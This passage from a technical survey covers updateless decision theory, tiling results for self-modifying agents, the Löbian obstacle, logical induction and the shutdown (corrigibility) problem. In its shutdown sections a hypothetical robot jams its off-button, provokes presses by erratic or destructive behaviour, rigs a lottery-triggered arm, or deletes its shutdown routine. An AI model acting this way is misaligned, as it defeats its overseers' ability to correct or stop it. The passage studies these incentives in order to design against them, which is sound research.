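The symbol $\pi^*$ is the agent's own name for its policy, so the condition $\pi^*(o)=a$ means "on observing $o$, I do $a$". The expectation uses the prior, whereas an EDT agent would also condition on having observed $o$. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that UDT 1.0 does not condition on the observation, which is why a UDT agent pays on heads in counterfactual mugging. The definition is circular because the agent has to refer to its policy to choose it. A program can do this with a quine, a standard trick that lets it work with a description of its own code.

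In 2010 Dai pointed out a fault in this version. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second time, and has it press again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks it presses green on the other occasion with probability $g$, then green is worth $10g$ and red is worth $5(1-g)$, so it presses red whenever $g$ is below 1/3. The same reasoning applies on both occasions, so an agent with a $g$ this low presses red twice and gets $5, and its low estimate of $g$ is correct.

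The problem arises because the agent has two responses that need to match. If the agent weren't told which occasion it was, it would have only one observation and one response to choose, and UDT 1.0 would press green.

Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;E\big[u\mid \pi^*=\pi\big].$$

The agent now compares four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green both times.

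### Two short proofs

A property *tiles* if an agent that has it has no motive to remove it from its later selves or successors. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 tiles by comparing a policy with its effective policy, which behaves the same from outside. They assume *Policy Fairness*, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

Their Theorem 1 states that, under Policy Fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that contains self-modifications. The effective policy of any such policy $\pi_m$ contains no self-modifications, so it is its own effective policy. Both policies thus have the same effective policy, and so the same expected utility, which means the agent could have chosen the effective policy instead of $\pi_m$. For instance, an agent at the buttons might consider pressing green and modifying itself to press green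 again. This is worth $10, but so is the policy of pressing green both times without self-modification.

Whether Policy Fairness is reasonable depends on what one counts as fair. According to a page on the Alignment Forum, an updateless agent regards a problem as fair if the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any input, including inputs it never receives. An agent that updates accepts only problems in which the payoff depends on what it does given the inputs it receives. By the updating agent's standard, counterfactual mugging is unfair. Policy Fairness also excludes any reward for thinking less. A reflex that gives the same responses as a long calculation has the same effective policy, so the theorem does not account for the time the reflex would save.

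Like resolute choice, this way of avoiding self-modification doesn't depend on maximising expected utility. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the theorem because a single calculation settles everything, so the agent at one time never has to trust itself at another. A capable agent can't work like this, since it would have to decide in advance what to do in every situation it might meet. They want a result that respects what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the *Vingean principle* in 2013. Under this principle, the agent may be unable to predict what its successor will do, and must trust it on the basis of more abstract properties.

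UDT 1.0 is more promising in this respect because it chooses each response while uncertain about the others. But in the button problem, a pessimistic UDT 1.0 agent would pay up to $5 for the ability to press green and force a second green press. Theorem 2 excludes such cases by assuming *Policy Coordination*. This requires that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of that policy's responses, judged on its own, is at least as good as the agent's response to the same observation. The button problem violates this assumption because two green presses are worth more than two red ones, but the pessimist thinks a single green press is worth nothing.

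Given both assumptions, suppose that at some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action $a_m$ to every ordinary action. Its policy then includes $a_m$. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of that policy is equally good. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective version's response at this observation, judged on its own, is at least as good as $a_m$. But that response is an ordinary action, which contradicts the supposition.

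Demski and colleagues point out that this agent trusts itself only because they assumed it believes its decisions are good. In the proof, the agent never reasons about how its later self will choose.

### The longer proof for UDT 1.0

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion from assumptions about what the agent knows about its own decision procedure. An example helps in following the proof. A courier makes one delivery in the morning and another in the afternoon. In the morning, taking the van is worth 3 and cycling is worth 5. In the afternoon, taking the van is worth 4 and cycling is worth 1. The two amounts are added, so her best plan is to cycle in the morning and drive in the afternoon, for a total of 9. In the morning she could also take the van and, on the way, train herself to cycle in the afternoon.

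Under *Limited Self-Modification*, a self-modifying action $a_m$ forces exactly one response $\bar a$, at one other observation $\bar o$, and $\bar a$ is not itself a self-modification. The action $\hat a$ imitates $a_m$ without modifying anything. The proof has six steps.

1. *Fine-Grained Fairness* says that the self-modifying action is worth exactly as much as its imitation would be if the agent were going to respond with $\bar a$ anyway:
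$$E[u\mid\pi^*(o)=a_m]=E[u\mid\pi^*(o)=\hat a,\ \pi^*(\bar o)=\bar a].$$
For the courier this is 3 + 1 = 4.

2. Keep the forced response, but replace the imitation with the best ordinary action $a$. This can't lower the value, because the imitation is an ordinary action itself. If the courier is going to cycle in the afternoon, she does best to cycle in the morning too, for 6.

3. Now replace the forced response with the best one as well. The result is the value of the best pair:
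$$\max_{a'}\max_{a}E[u\mid\pi^*(o)=a,\ \pi^*(\bar o)=a'].$$
The courier gets 9 by cycling and then driving.

4. So far every condition has named a particular response, such as "I take the van in the afternoon". *Faith in Joint Argmax* lets the proof replace the name with a description: "In the afternoon I take whichever vehicle belongs to the best pair." The assumption is that the agent expects at least as much given the description as it does given the named response.

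5. According to *Action Coordination*, the agent is certain that the response belonging to the best pair is also the best response at $\bar o$ judged singly. The courier satisfies this because the van is worth 3 more in the afternoon whatever she does in the morning.

6. *Knowledge of Decision Procedure* says that the agent is certain it chooses by UDT 1.0. It therefore already knows that it will take the best single response at $\bar o$, whatever that is, and supposing so adds nothing. The condition on $\bar o$ drops out, which leaves
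$$\max_{a}E[u\mid\pi^*(o)=a],$$
the value of the best ordinary action.

Each step keeps the value the same or raises it, so the self-modifying action is worth no more than the best ordinary one. (The printed proof calls the assumptions in steps 4 and 5 "Generalized Faith in Argmax" and "Weak Action Coordination".)

The table applies the steps of the proof to this courier and to two agents that each violate one assumption. The first is the pessimist at the buttons, who is sure it presses red on the other occasion and considers forcing a second green. The second is a courier who considers cycling now and drilling herself to drive later. She knows that driving is better in the afternoon but is only 80% sure that her own calculation will give that result.

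| Quantity | Courier | Pessimist at the buttons | Doubtful courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The self-modifying action | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Imitation plus forced response (step 1) | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Best action plus forced response (step 2) | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Best pair, named (step 3) | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Best pair, described (step 4) | 9 | 10 | 8.4 |
| Best single response at $\bar o$, described (step 5) | 9 | 5 | 8.4 |
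| Best ordinary action (step 6) | 9 | 5 | 8.4 |

The pessimist fails at step 5. The best pair of responses includes green, but the pessimist judges red best when it evaluates responses one at a time, so it would pay up to $5 to modify itself. An optimist that expects to press green on the other occasion faces the same buttons and passes every step. Whether Action Coordination holds therefore depends on the agent's beliefs as well as the payoffs.

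Demski and colleagues give an earlier version of the theorem in an appendix, with a stricter assumption. The agent must expect that learning its response at one observation wouldn't change which response is best at another. The courier meets this condition, but even the optimist at the buttons doesn't, because it would switch to red if it learned that it pressed red on the other occasion.

### Knowing how good a choice will be

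The doubtful courier fails at step 4. Given the description, she expects 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4, but the drill would guarantee her 9, so it is worth 0.6 to her. It would be worth nothing to her only if she expected the full 9 from her later choice.

Demski and colleagues consider this requirement one of the main weaknesses of their theorem. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The theorem technically satisfies the Vingean principle, because the agent doesn't have to predict its response. But the agent's estimate of the response's value has to be as good as if it had predicted the response.

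The estimate may also be too high. If the courier expected her afternoon choice to bring her total to 10, which is impossible, she would satisfy Faith in Joint Argmax and leave herself unchanged, even if she then chose badly. The theorem rules out a motive for self-modification, but the agent might still gain from it.

They also acknowledge that the agent needs to reason about its own expectations, as when the courier considers what her calculation will return. An ordinary probability distribution doesn't allow for this. In 2013 Paul Christiano and others proposed a framework for probabilities that refer to themselves, but no computer could run it. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 description of his research plans, Demski raises the same difficulty for *reflective oracles*, idealised devices that can predict the output of any computation, including their own. An agent with such a device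 could easily trust a successor, because it could look up everything the successor would do.

The limits on self-modification are severe too. Real rewrites change many responses at once, and one rewrite may lead to another. Demski and colleagues expect that others can relax these limits but not remove them, at least for an agent that learns. Such an agent can't find out from experience whether a permanent change was good, because at any time it has seen only some of the consequences.

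The theorems also assume that a self-modification is certain to work and that the agent knows which of its actions are self-modifying. Demski's second paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops both assumptions. According to his *Understanding Trust Project Update* of January 2026, the agent in that paper assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. He calls the paper an incremental improvement.

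### Why a proof-based agent can't trust its equal

Research on tiling began with agents that reason by proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, considers an agent that acts only after proving that the action meets some criterion, such as safety. The agent writes its proofs in a mathematical theory $T$ and would like to switch on a successor that also acts only on proofs in $T$.

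Since the agent can't foresee which proofs the successor will find, it has to approve them all in advance. For every action $b$, it must prove in $T$ that if $T$ proves $b$ safe, then $b$ is safe. In symbols, it must prove $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$, where $\varphi$ means "$b$ is safe" and $\Box\varphi$ means "$T$ proves $\varphi$". This requirement seems harmless because the agent already relies on $T$ for its own decisions.

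In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published *Löb's theorem*: if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$. It holds for any theory that contains enough arithmetic and follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$, and add to $T$ the assumption that $\varphi$ is false. The enlarged theory proves that $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$. It therefore proves its own consistency, because it would be inconsistent only if $T$ did prove $\varphi$. By Gödel's theorem the enlarged theory must be inconsistent, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

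An agent that could approve its successor's proofs in general could therefore prove every action safe, including dangerous ones. A sound theory doesn't allow this. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but that successor can only approve one with a still weaker theory, so the agents lose reasoning power with each succession.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a machine about to rewrite itself is no better off, since it can't even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it uses now. One way out is to let the second agent find proofs but not act, leaving the first agent to decide what to do with them. In a self-modifying machine, this might mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code. The problem becomes much harder if the second agent is allowed to act.

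Other ways around the obstacle work in toy problems. In one such problem, a program must always say yes to chocolate, and so must any program it accepts as its replacement. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reports a solution that Wei Dai sent by email. Program X accepts Y if ordinary arithmetic proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and that Y accepts only successors that X would accept. X never has to rely on Y's proofs, and it can accept an exact copy of itself. But if Y used a stronger proof system to find successors, Y might accept some that X wouldn't, and X would have to reject Y.

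*Working through a small tiling result*, a post from May 2025, takes another approach to the same problem. The program proves that proofs of safety will exist in the future, rather than trying to prove safety directly. The post describes the idea as old and the result as likely to be brittle.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

In 2013 Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removed a reason to think that no probabilistic agent could tile, though he didn't prove that any does. An agent that compares expected utilities can also appoint a successor that it considers 99% reliable if the alternatives are worse, whereas a proof-based agent has to rule out every failure.

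The remaining 1% matters if there are many handovers. If each successor has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that none of the first 100 does is only 37%. A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* suggests requiring the chance of failure to shrink from one successor to the next. If it starts at 0.5% and halves each time, the total chance of failure stays below 1% however long the chain is. An agent would need some grounds for expecting each successor to be more reliable than the last.

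Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach. In his comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, he says it is better to prove that the whole system has certain safety properties, and that these properties tile, than to require a proof for every action. One reader asked whether researchers could avoid much of the difficulty by assuming that part of the learning algorithm stays fixed. Demski replied that without knowing what algorithm a system has learned, researchers can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views on self-improvement.

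Assigning probabilities is also difficult because a reasoner with limited time, like the doubtful courier, doesn't know everything that follows from what it believes. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues developed a theory of such reasoners in *Logical Induction* (2016). A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Its beliefs need not be perfectly coherent, but no bookmaker with limited computing power can make unlimited money from it while risking only a fixed amount.

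Logical inductors come to trust their own later beliefs. If $P_n$ gives the probabilities on day $n$ and $P_m$ those on some later day, then, very roughly and for large $n$,

$$P_n\big(\varphi\mid P_m(\varphi)>p\big)\;\gtrsim\;p.$$

In words, if the inductor learns that it will later consider a statement more than 70% likely, it considers the statement at least about 70% likely now. This is an approximate form of Reflection for beliefs that change through calculation. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why it isn't enough for the inductor's present probability to equal its expected later probability, a condition that the courier who reversed every forecast also met.

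The inductor's trust in its later probabilities can't be exact. Consider the sentence "tomorrow my probability for this sentence will be below one half". Given that tomorrow's probability will be at least one half, the sentence is false, so the inductor should assign it probability zero, but exact trust would require at least one half. The theorem avoids this contradiction by giving the inductor its later probabilities only to limited precision.

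Demski and colleagues want to base a realistic version of UDT on logical induction, but they face two problems. The first is that UDT relies on the prior, and an inductor's earliest beliefs are almost arbitrary because it has done little computation. An agent should therefore act as if it had learned the results of its calculations whenever that benefits it, as it does with the trial flips in the mugging with a biased coin. They don't yet know which conditions on the prior would make an agent do this.

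The second problem is what to count as an observation. An agent's beliefs change as it thinks longer, even without new input, so its policy has to assign an action to each complete belief state. To evaluate that policy, the agent needs a probability for every belief state it might be in. But a statement that lists all of an inductor's current probabilities is much longer than any statement the inductor has assigned a probability to so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor with extra rules for such long statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with a few more conditions, UDT 1.0 would tile in this setting. One condition is that the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. Another, from Martín Soto, is that an agent that believes a general claim also believes each instance of it, even when the statement of that instance is very long.

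### Errors that vanish on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to remove the requirement that the agent know exactly what its later choice will be worth. The note names no author and shows no sign of having been reviewed. It cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it was written after that.

Its first result is that if an agent underestimates its later choice by at most $\varepsilon$, a self-modifying action is worth at most $\varepsilon$ more than the best ordinary one. This is because the proof of Theorem 3 uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, and the steps that follow are equalities, so the error does not grow. For the doubtful courier, both the underestimate and the value of the drill are 0.6.

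The note deals similarly with errors in the last two steps. With utilities between 0 and 1, doubts about Action Coordination add an error of at most the probability that it fails given the supposition before step 5, plus the probability that it fails given the supposition after step 5. If each probability is 1%, the added error is at most 0.02. Doubts about the agent's own procedure have the same kind of limit.

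If the agent faces the same problem repeatedly, then under the note's conditions the average error over all rounds so far tends to zero, and so does the average strength of the agent's preference for modifying itself. This result relies on a theory that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer published in 2023, in which an agent tests hypotheses that predict certain rewards and records whether those rewards arrive.

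This is weaker than a guarantee that the agent never wants to modify itself. An agent that makes errors only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, each as large as possible, makes 100 errors in the first 10,000 rounds. Its average error is then 1% of the maximum and keeps falling, but it never stops making large errors. It might prefer to modify itself in any of those rounds, and if the change is permanent, one such round is enough to alter its behavior from then on. The note still assumes Limited Self-Modification, so each change can fix only a single response. A guarantee for agents that can rewrite more of themselves would have to limit the error in every round.

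The note's first version of the result also assumes that what the agent does at one observation is no evidence of what it does at another. Without this assumption, even with repetition, an agent can reject a response that is better whatever it does at the other observation. Suppose response A is worth 0.9 if the agent responds well at the other observation and 0.2 if it responds badly, while B is worth 0.8 and 0.1. If the agent takes A as a sign that it responds badly there and B as a sign that it responds well, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, and chooses B. It makes much the same mistake as the EDT investor who paid to make a scandal less likely.

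The note offers two replacements for this assumption. The first requires the agent's response to be the best partner for every response it might give at the other observation, which the agent can check for itself. The courier's morning choice of the bicycle meets this condition. Neither button does, since the best partner for red is red and for green is green. If the condition holds, the agent still tiles, but it may never find the best policy.

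The second replacement is a commitment to keep exploring. The agent tries every pair of responses infinitely often, but increasingly rarely, so the trials barely reduce its average reward. At the buttons, it would keep trying all four pairs until it had learned that two greens give the highest reward. This requires no assumption about how the payoffs are related, but the problem must repeat with stable rewards, so an agent that chooses only once can't use it. Everitt and colleagues observed that an agent may want to remove its own tendency to explore, so the commitment also needs protection. The note assumes that the agent keeps the commitment.

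All these results concern an agent that modifies itself and keeps using the same system of probabilities. The note leaves open the case where the agent builds a successor with its own system of probabilities, which would mean exchanging judgements between two separate systems.

### Where the prior comes from

How well a UDT agent does depends on the prior it uses to judge its policies. For example, a predictor might ask the agent for $10 and explain that she would have given it $100 if 1,003 had been prime, provided she expected it to pay when 1,003 is not prime. The number is not prime, since 1,003 = 17 × 59. If the agent's prior lacks this fact and treats the two cases as equally likely, paying is worth $45 beforehand, as in the original mugging, and the agent pays. If the prior includes the factorisation, paying is worth −$10 and the agent refuses. Both agents follow UDT, and neither wants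 to modify itself.

Demski's February 2026 essay *Coherent Care* describes this as a real drawback of the theory. UDT picks out the best procedure for any given decision problem in which the agent's beliefs match what happens to agents like it. But it doesn't supply one procedure that is best for all such problems, because the prior comes from the agent, not the decision problem. CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs (and, for CDT, its views about causes). They do worse on some problems, but they don't require deciding which mathematical truths an agent should take itself to have known at the start.

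A related complaint is that an agent that always uses its first prior does not, in some senses, learn. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a compromise that lets the agent revise some of the probabilities it uses to judge policies, without fully updating on what it observes. Such an agent could correct its prior on discovering that 1,003 is composite and still pay in the mugging with a coin. But it needs a rule for which discoveries should change the prior. If Sandy, who bet on digits of π, let every result of her own calculations change her prior, she would get no offers.

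*Coherent Care* also suggests giving the agent its prior along with its present beliefs each time it chooses. That would settle which prior it uses, but not whether the prior is any good. Demski has since turned to agents that do update. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile on the site of a research training programme, he now gives perfecting decision theory a lower priority and uses two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress, to study when one should trust the other.

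## A shutdown button as an observation that changes the goal

An agent that judges outcomes by its present utility function has a motive to stop its programmers from correcting a mistake in that function or switching the agent off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to build an agent without this motive. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with whatever its programmers regard as a correction. At a minimum, it must let them alter it or turn it off, must not deceive or manipulate them, and must repair broken safety measures or, failing that, report them. It must also preserve their ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

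One quick answer is to penalise deception and manipulation within the utility function. But the agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would have reason to look for methods that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover, much as Omohundro's program looked for ways around its revulsion. Another answer is to leave the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it wants to learn from people. Suppose it is meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are unhappy. It might try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would still resist being turned off while it was drugging them.

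### The model and its five requirements

Soares and colleagues study a simple case, a button that tells the agent to shut down. The agent takes an action $a_1$. Its programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, it takes a second action, $a_2$. The programmers have two utility functions. $U_N$, for normal operation, is their first attempt to state what they want, and it may be wrong. $U_S$ rewards a safe shutdown. They need to combine the two into a single function $U$, so that an agent maximising the expectation of $U$ meets five requirements:

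1. After a press, it shuts down.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents, including successors, only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects, it maximises $U_N$.

The fourth requirement covers self-modification, since an agent that rewrites itself creates its own successor.

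Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the third requirement because he doesn't assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The model also assumes that $U_S$ is given, although a safe shutdown is hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of its machinery at once, but if it dismantled the building first, parts of the agent would keep running for days.

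### Switching between two goals

The crudest design adds a shutdown routine to the code of an agent that still maximises $U_N$. The Arbital page *Utility indifference* explains why this fails if the agent can edit its code. The agent predicts that the routine will lead to lower expected $U_N$, so it deletes the routine. It is in the same position as Anna, the courier who wanted to lock away the van.

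The programmers could instead make the agent want to shut down when somebody presses the button, by letting $U$ equal $U_S$ in that case and $U_N$ otherwise. Like Beth, who bribed the forecaster, the agent then has a motive to influence which observation it makes.

Suppose a robot courier has three options in the morning. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 20% chance that its owner will press it, and the deliveries are worth 10 if she doesn't. It can spend an hour jamming the button, which rules out a press but reduces the value of the deliveries to 9. Or it can spend the hour driving erratically, which also reduces their value to 9 and raises the chance of a press to 90%. Let $c$ be the utility of shutting down after a press.

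| Morning action | Chance of a press | Value if $c=2$ | Value if $c=10$ | Value if $c=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 20% | 8.4 | 10 | 12 |
| Jam the button | 0% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Drive erratically | 90% | 2.7 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

The robot jams the button if $c$ is below 5 and provokes a press if $c$ is above about 10.1. If the utility penalty for interfering with the button were only 0.01 instead of 1, the range in which the robot does neither would shrink to between 9.95 and 10.001. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that, for any action that carries a utility penalty but makes a press less likely, the agent will prefer the action to doing nothing if the utility of shutting down is low enough. The same is true of any such action that makes a press more likely, if the utility of shutting down is high enough. They consider the second case potentially very dangerous,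 because an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose to make people press it. According to Thorstad, Elliott Thornley proved a more general theorem of this kind in 2024.

Setting $c$ to 10, the value of a normal day, works here, but that value can change. If the robot learns of a contract that makes the day worth 30, leaving the button alone is worth 26 and jamming it is worth 29. If a breakdown leaves the day worth only 3, leaving the button alone is worth 4.4 and driving erratically is worth 9.2.

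### Compensation for a press

*Utility indifference* replaces the constant with a term that adjusts to the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues adapted it from an idea of Armstrong's, who is one of the paper's authors. They leave $U$ equal to $U_N$ if there is no press, and make it equal to $U_S+f(a_1)$ if there is one, where

$$f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-E[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1].$$

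The first part adds the utility the agent could have expected without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second part subtracts the utility it expects from $U_S$, which removes its reason to cause one.

The value of $f$ is the same for every $a_2$, so it has no effect on which $a_2$ is best. After a press, the agent chooses $a_2$ by $U_S$ alone, and we can work out $f$ from that choice. So the definition is not circular, even though the expectation of $U_S$ depends on the agent's choice of $a_2$, which depends on $U$, which contains $f$.

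The value of the first action is then

$$\begin{aligned}E[U;a_1]&=P(\text{no press};a_1)\,E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]\\&\quad+P(\text{press};a_1)\,\big(E[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1]+f(a_1)\big)\\&=E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1].\end{aligned}$$

The large bracket equals $E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]$ by the definition of $f$, and the two probabilities add up to 1.

Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 to the robot, and each of the two ways of interfering is worth 9. So the robot leaves the button alone, and would do so whatever the chance of a press and whatever the day was worth. If its owner presses the button, it shuts down. Until then, it behaves exactly like an agent that maximises $U_N$ and is certain that nobody will press the button.

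The robot doesn't protect the button, though. Armstrong points out in his 2015 paper on value selection that an indifferent agent may dismantle the button if it needs the raw materials. The formula also has two worse consequences.

### A lottery ticket and a rigged button

Suppose the robot's $U_N$ is the amount of money it makes, and its owner has no plans to press the button. A lottery ticket costs \$1 and has a one in ten million chance of winning \$1,000,000. The expected winnings are 10 cents, so buying the ticket loses 90 cents on average, and the robot doesn't buy it.

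Now suppose it can also build a small arm that presses the button if the ticket loses. With the arm in place, nobody has pressed the button only if the ticket has won, so

$$E[U_N\mid\text{no press};\text{ticket and arm}]=999{,}999.$$

The robot buys the ticket and builds the arm. It would do so even if the ticket cost \$999,999. In all but one case in ten million, it loses the price of the ticket and shuts down.

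The compensation causes the trouble because it depends only on $a_1$, so it is the same whether the robot has lost or won. A robot that has lost receives what it could have expected without a press, which, with the arm in place, is the value of having won.

Soares and colleagues use a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5, while building an arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, so the agent builds the arm, which violates the third requirement. The second requirement is violated in a similar case, where there is already an arm that presses the button on heads. The toss is worth 0 with that arm in place and 5 without it, so the agent removes the arm. Similarly, if the programmers would shut the agent down whenever it got excellent news by the standard of its flawed $U_N$, the agent would have an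 incentive to change that tendency. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to acting destructively after bad luck, to make sure that somebody pressed the button.

The agent resembles the EDT investor who paid a researcher \$100 million because paying was good news. Soares and colleagues note the similarity to EDT and suggest that the agent might avoid the mistake by using counterfactual reasoning instead of conditional probabilities. It would then conclude that this losing ticket would still have lost if nobody had pressed the button.

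### Shutdown behaviour loses its value

$U_S$ no longer appears in the value of the first action. Suppose the robot spends the morning writing software for a fleet of drones. It can include a routine that lands them safely if somebody presses the button, but the extra work reduces the value of the day from 10 to 9.99. Without the routine, the drones will keep flying after a press. Under $U_S$, that outcome is worth −1,000,000 and a complete shutdown is worth 0.

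| | With the landing routine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| $U_N$ if there is no press | 9.99 | 10 |
| $U_S$ if there is a press | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Compensation $f(a_1)$ | 9.99 | 1,000,010 |
| Total if there is a press | 9.99 | 10 |

The robot leaves out the routine. This makes a shutdown disastrous, but the compensation grows by the same amount, and the robot gains 0.01 whether or not anybody presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept any loss in $U_S$ in exchange for any gain in $U_N$, however small.

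The robot treats its own shutdown routine the same way. Because it has no incentive to manipulate the button, it also has no incentive to remain an agent that obeys it. If deleting the routine would free some memory and make deliveries slightly faster, the robot deletes it. An agent that still had the routine would shut down after a press, as the first requirement demands, but the robot may have deleted the routine by then. It does so even though it correctly predicts how its successor will behave, because the successor is better by its present utility function.

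Arbital also considers whether the programmers could avoid this by keeping the compensation out of the agent's utility function and recalculating it themselves from time to time. The agent would then disapprove of later versions of itself that used a different compensation, so it would have a reason to prevent the recalculation. If the agent's utility function already includes the later compensation, the agent deletes the routine as before.

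### Whether another combination would work

The physicist Max Tegmark asked Fallenstein whether every way of combining $U_N$ and $U_S$ has these faults, including ways that don't simply add a term to $U_S$. Fallenstein answered that the question is either trivial or not yet precise.

In the three-step model, a policy consists of a first action and a response to each possible observation. It is fairly clear that the agent should choose the best $a_2$ by $U_S$ after a press, and the best by $U_N$ otherwise. If we also require the agent to maximise $U_N$ before the press, in the sense of choosing the $a_1$ with the highest $E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]$, then we have fixed what it does in every situation, apart from ties. Many utility functions lead to this behaviour, and some may be very different from the one above, but an agent with any of them will buy the ticket, build the arm and leave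 out the landing routine.

Maximising $U_N$ before the press could also mean choosing $a_1$ to maximise expected $U_N$, using the true chance of a press. A robot that has shut down makes no deliveries, so leaving the button alone is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and jamming it is worth 9. The robot therefore jams the button. Other readings are possible, and Fallenstein thought that no theorem could settle which is reasonable.

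This answer shows that the two faults come from the requirements, not from an unlucky choice of formula. Avoiding them requires giving up part of the fifth requirement, at least as Soares and colleagues interpret it. They similarly argue that an agent that maximised only $U_N$ would leave out the landing routine, so an agent that acts exactly like it before the press can't also care about preserving its shutdown behaviour. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* later derived a conflict from more general conditions on indifference and betting. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), however, claims to meet the first, second, third and fifth requirements, and the fourth with an extension.

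### Armstrong's random event

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a different version. He imagined someone ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. Between the detonator and the explosives is a random event, such as a quantum measurement, which almost always lets the signal through. Armstrong makes the AI indifferent to the outcome of this event alone, by comparing only worlds that have the same history up to the event. For example, if the AI has already lost a lottery, its compensation is the utility it could expect after losing the lottery and surviving because the signal failed.

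Fallenstein wrote a version of this for the three-step model. If somebody presses the button and the signal gets through, the agent switches to $U_S$ with compensation. If the random event blocks the signal, it goes on with $U_N$. The value of the first action is then

$$\begin{aligned}&P(\text{no press};a_1)\,E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]\\&\quad+P(\text{press};a_1)\,E[U_N\mid\text{press, signal blocked};a_1].\end{aligned}$$

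If the robot has both the ticket and the arm, the first line contributes 999,999 with probability one in ten million. Otherwise the ticket loses, the arm presses the button, and the second line contributes −1. The expected total is −0.90, exactly the same as for the ticket without the arm, so the robot doesn't buy the ticket.

This depends on the agent having no influence over the random event. If it could influence the event, it could make a press certain and arrange for the signal to fail only if its ticket won. The second line would then be worth 999,999, and the agent would buy the ticket again. A quantum measurement would be hard to influence, and Armstrong recommends one partly because its probability stays constant. It also prevents the agent from discovering in advance that the signal can't fail. If the agent did discover this, calculating the compensation would require dividing zero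 by zero.

Under the repair, the agent acts on inaccurate probabilities. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent evaluates its earlier choices as if the signal had certainly failed, although it knows this almost never happens. Suppose the signal fails once in a million presses and the agent has \$1,000. It could arrange a press and offer a stranger a bet that pays the stranger the \$1,000 if the signal gets through and pays the agent \$10,000 if it fails. The agent values this bet at +\$10,000, but on average it loses about \$999.99. The stranger would gladly accept, and could take everything the agent owns.

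Soares and colleagues remark in passing that Armstrong's version prevents the loss of shutdown behaviour and leaves only the bad gambles. Fallenstein's formula doesn't support this, because $U_S$ is also missing from it. The robot would still leave out the landing routine, since doing so gains it 0.01 both when nobody presses the button and when somebody presses it but the signal fails. Armstrong's 2015 paper applies the same kind of compensation to any change from one utility function to another. In it, he concedes that such an agent might not preserve the machinery that updates its values, and would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. He says indifference requires this, though it may still be undesirable.

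In 2010 he had been more hopeful about self-improvement. He expected an AI with an indifferent utility function to replace that function only with another indifferent one, unless it had an outside reason not to, such as another agent that had sworn to blow up indifferent AIs. But he cautioned that this was not automatic, and that the AI might defeat the purpose in other ways, for example by placing a higher value on betrayal in worlds where the random event never occurs.

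### Giving shutdown a fixed weight

To make the agent care about its shutdown behaviour in advance, $U_S$ has to count for something when it chooses $a_1$. Arbital describes a simple way to arrange this, which is to use fixed weights in place of the real chance of a press:

$$0.75\,E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]+0.25\,E[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1].$$

The agent gains nothing just from changing the chance of a press, because the weights stay the same. The agent also includes the landing routine, because the morning's work is worth 0.75 × 9.99 ≈ 7.49 with the routine and 7.5 − 250,000 = −249,992.5 without it.

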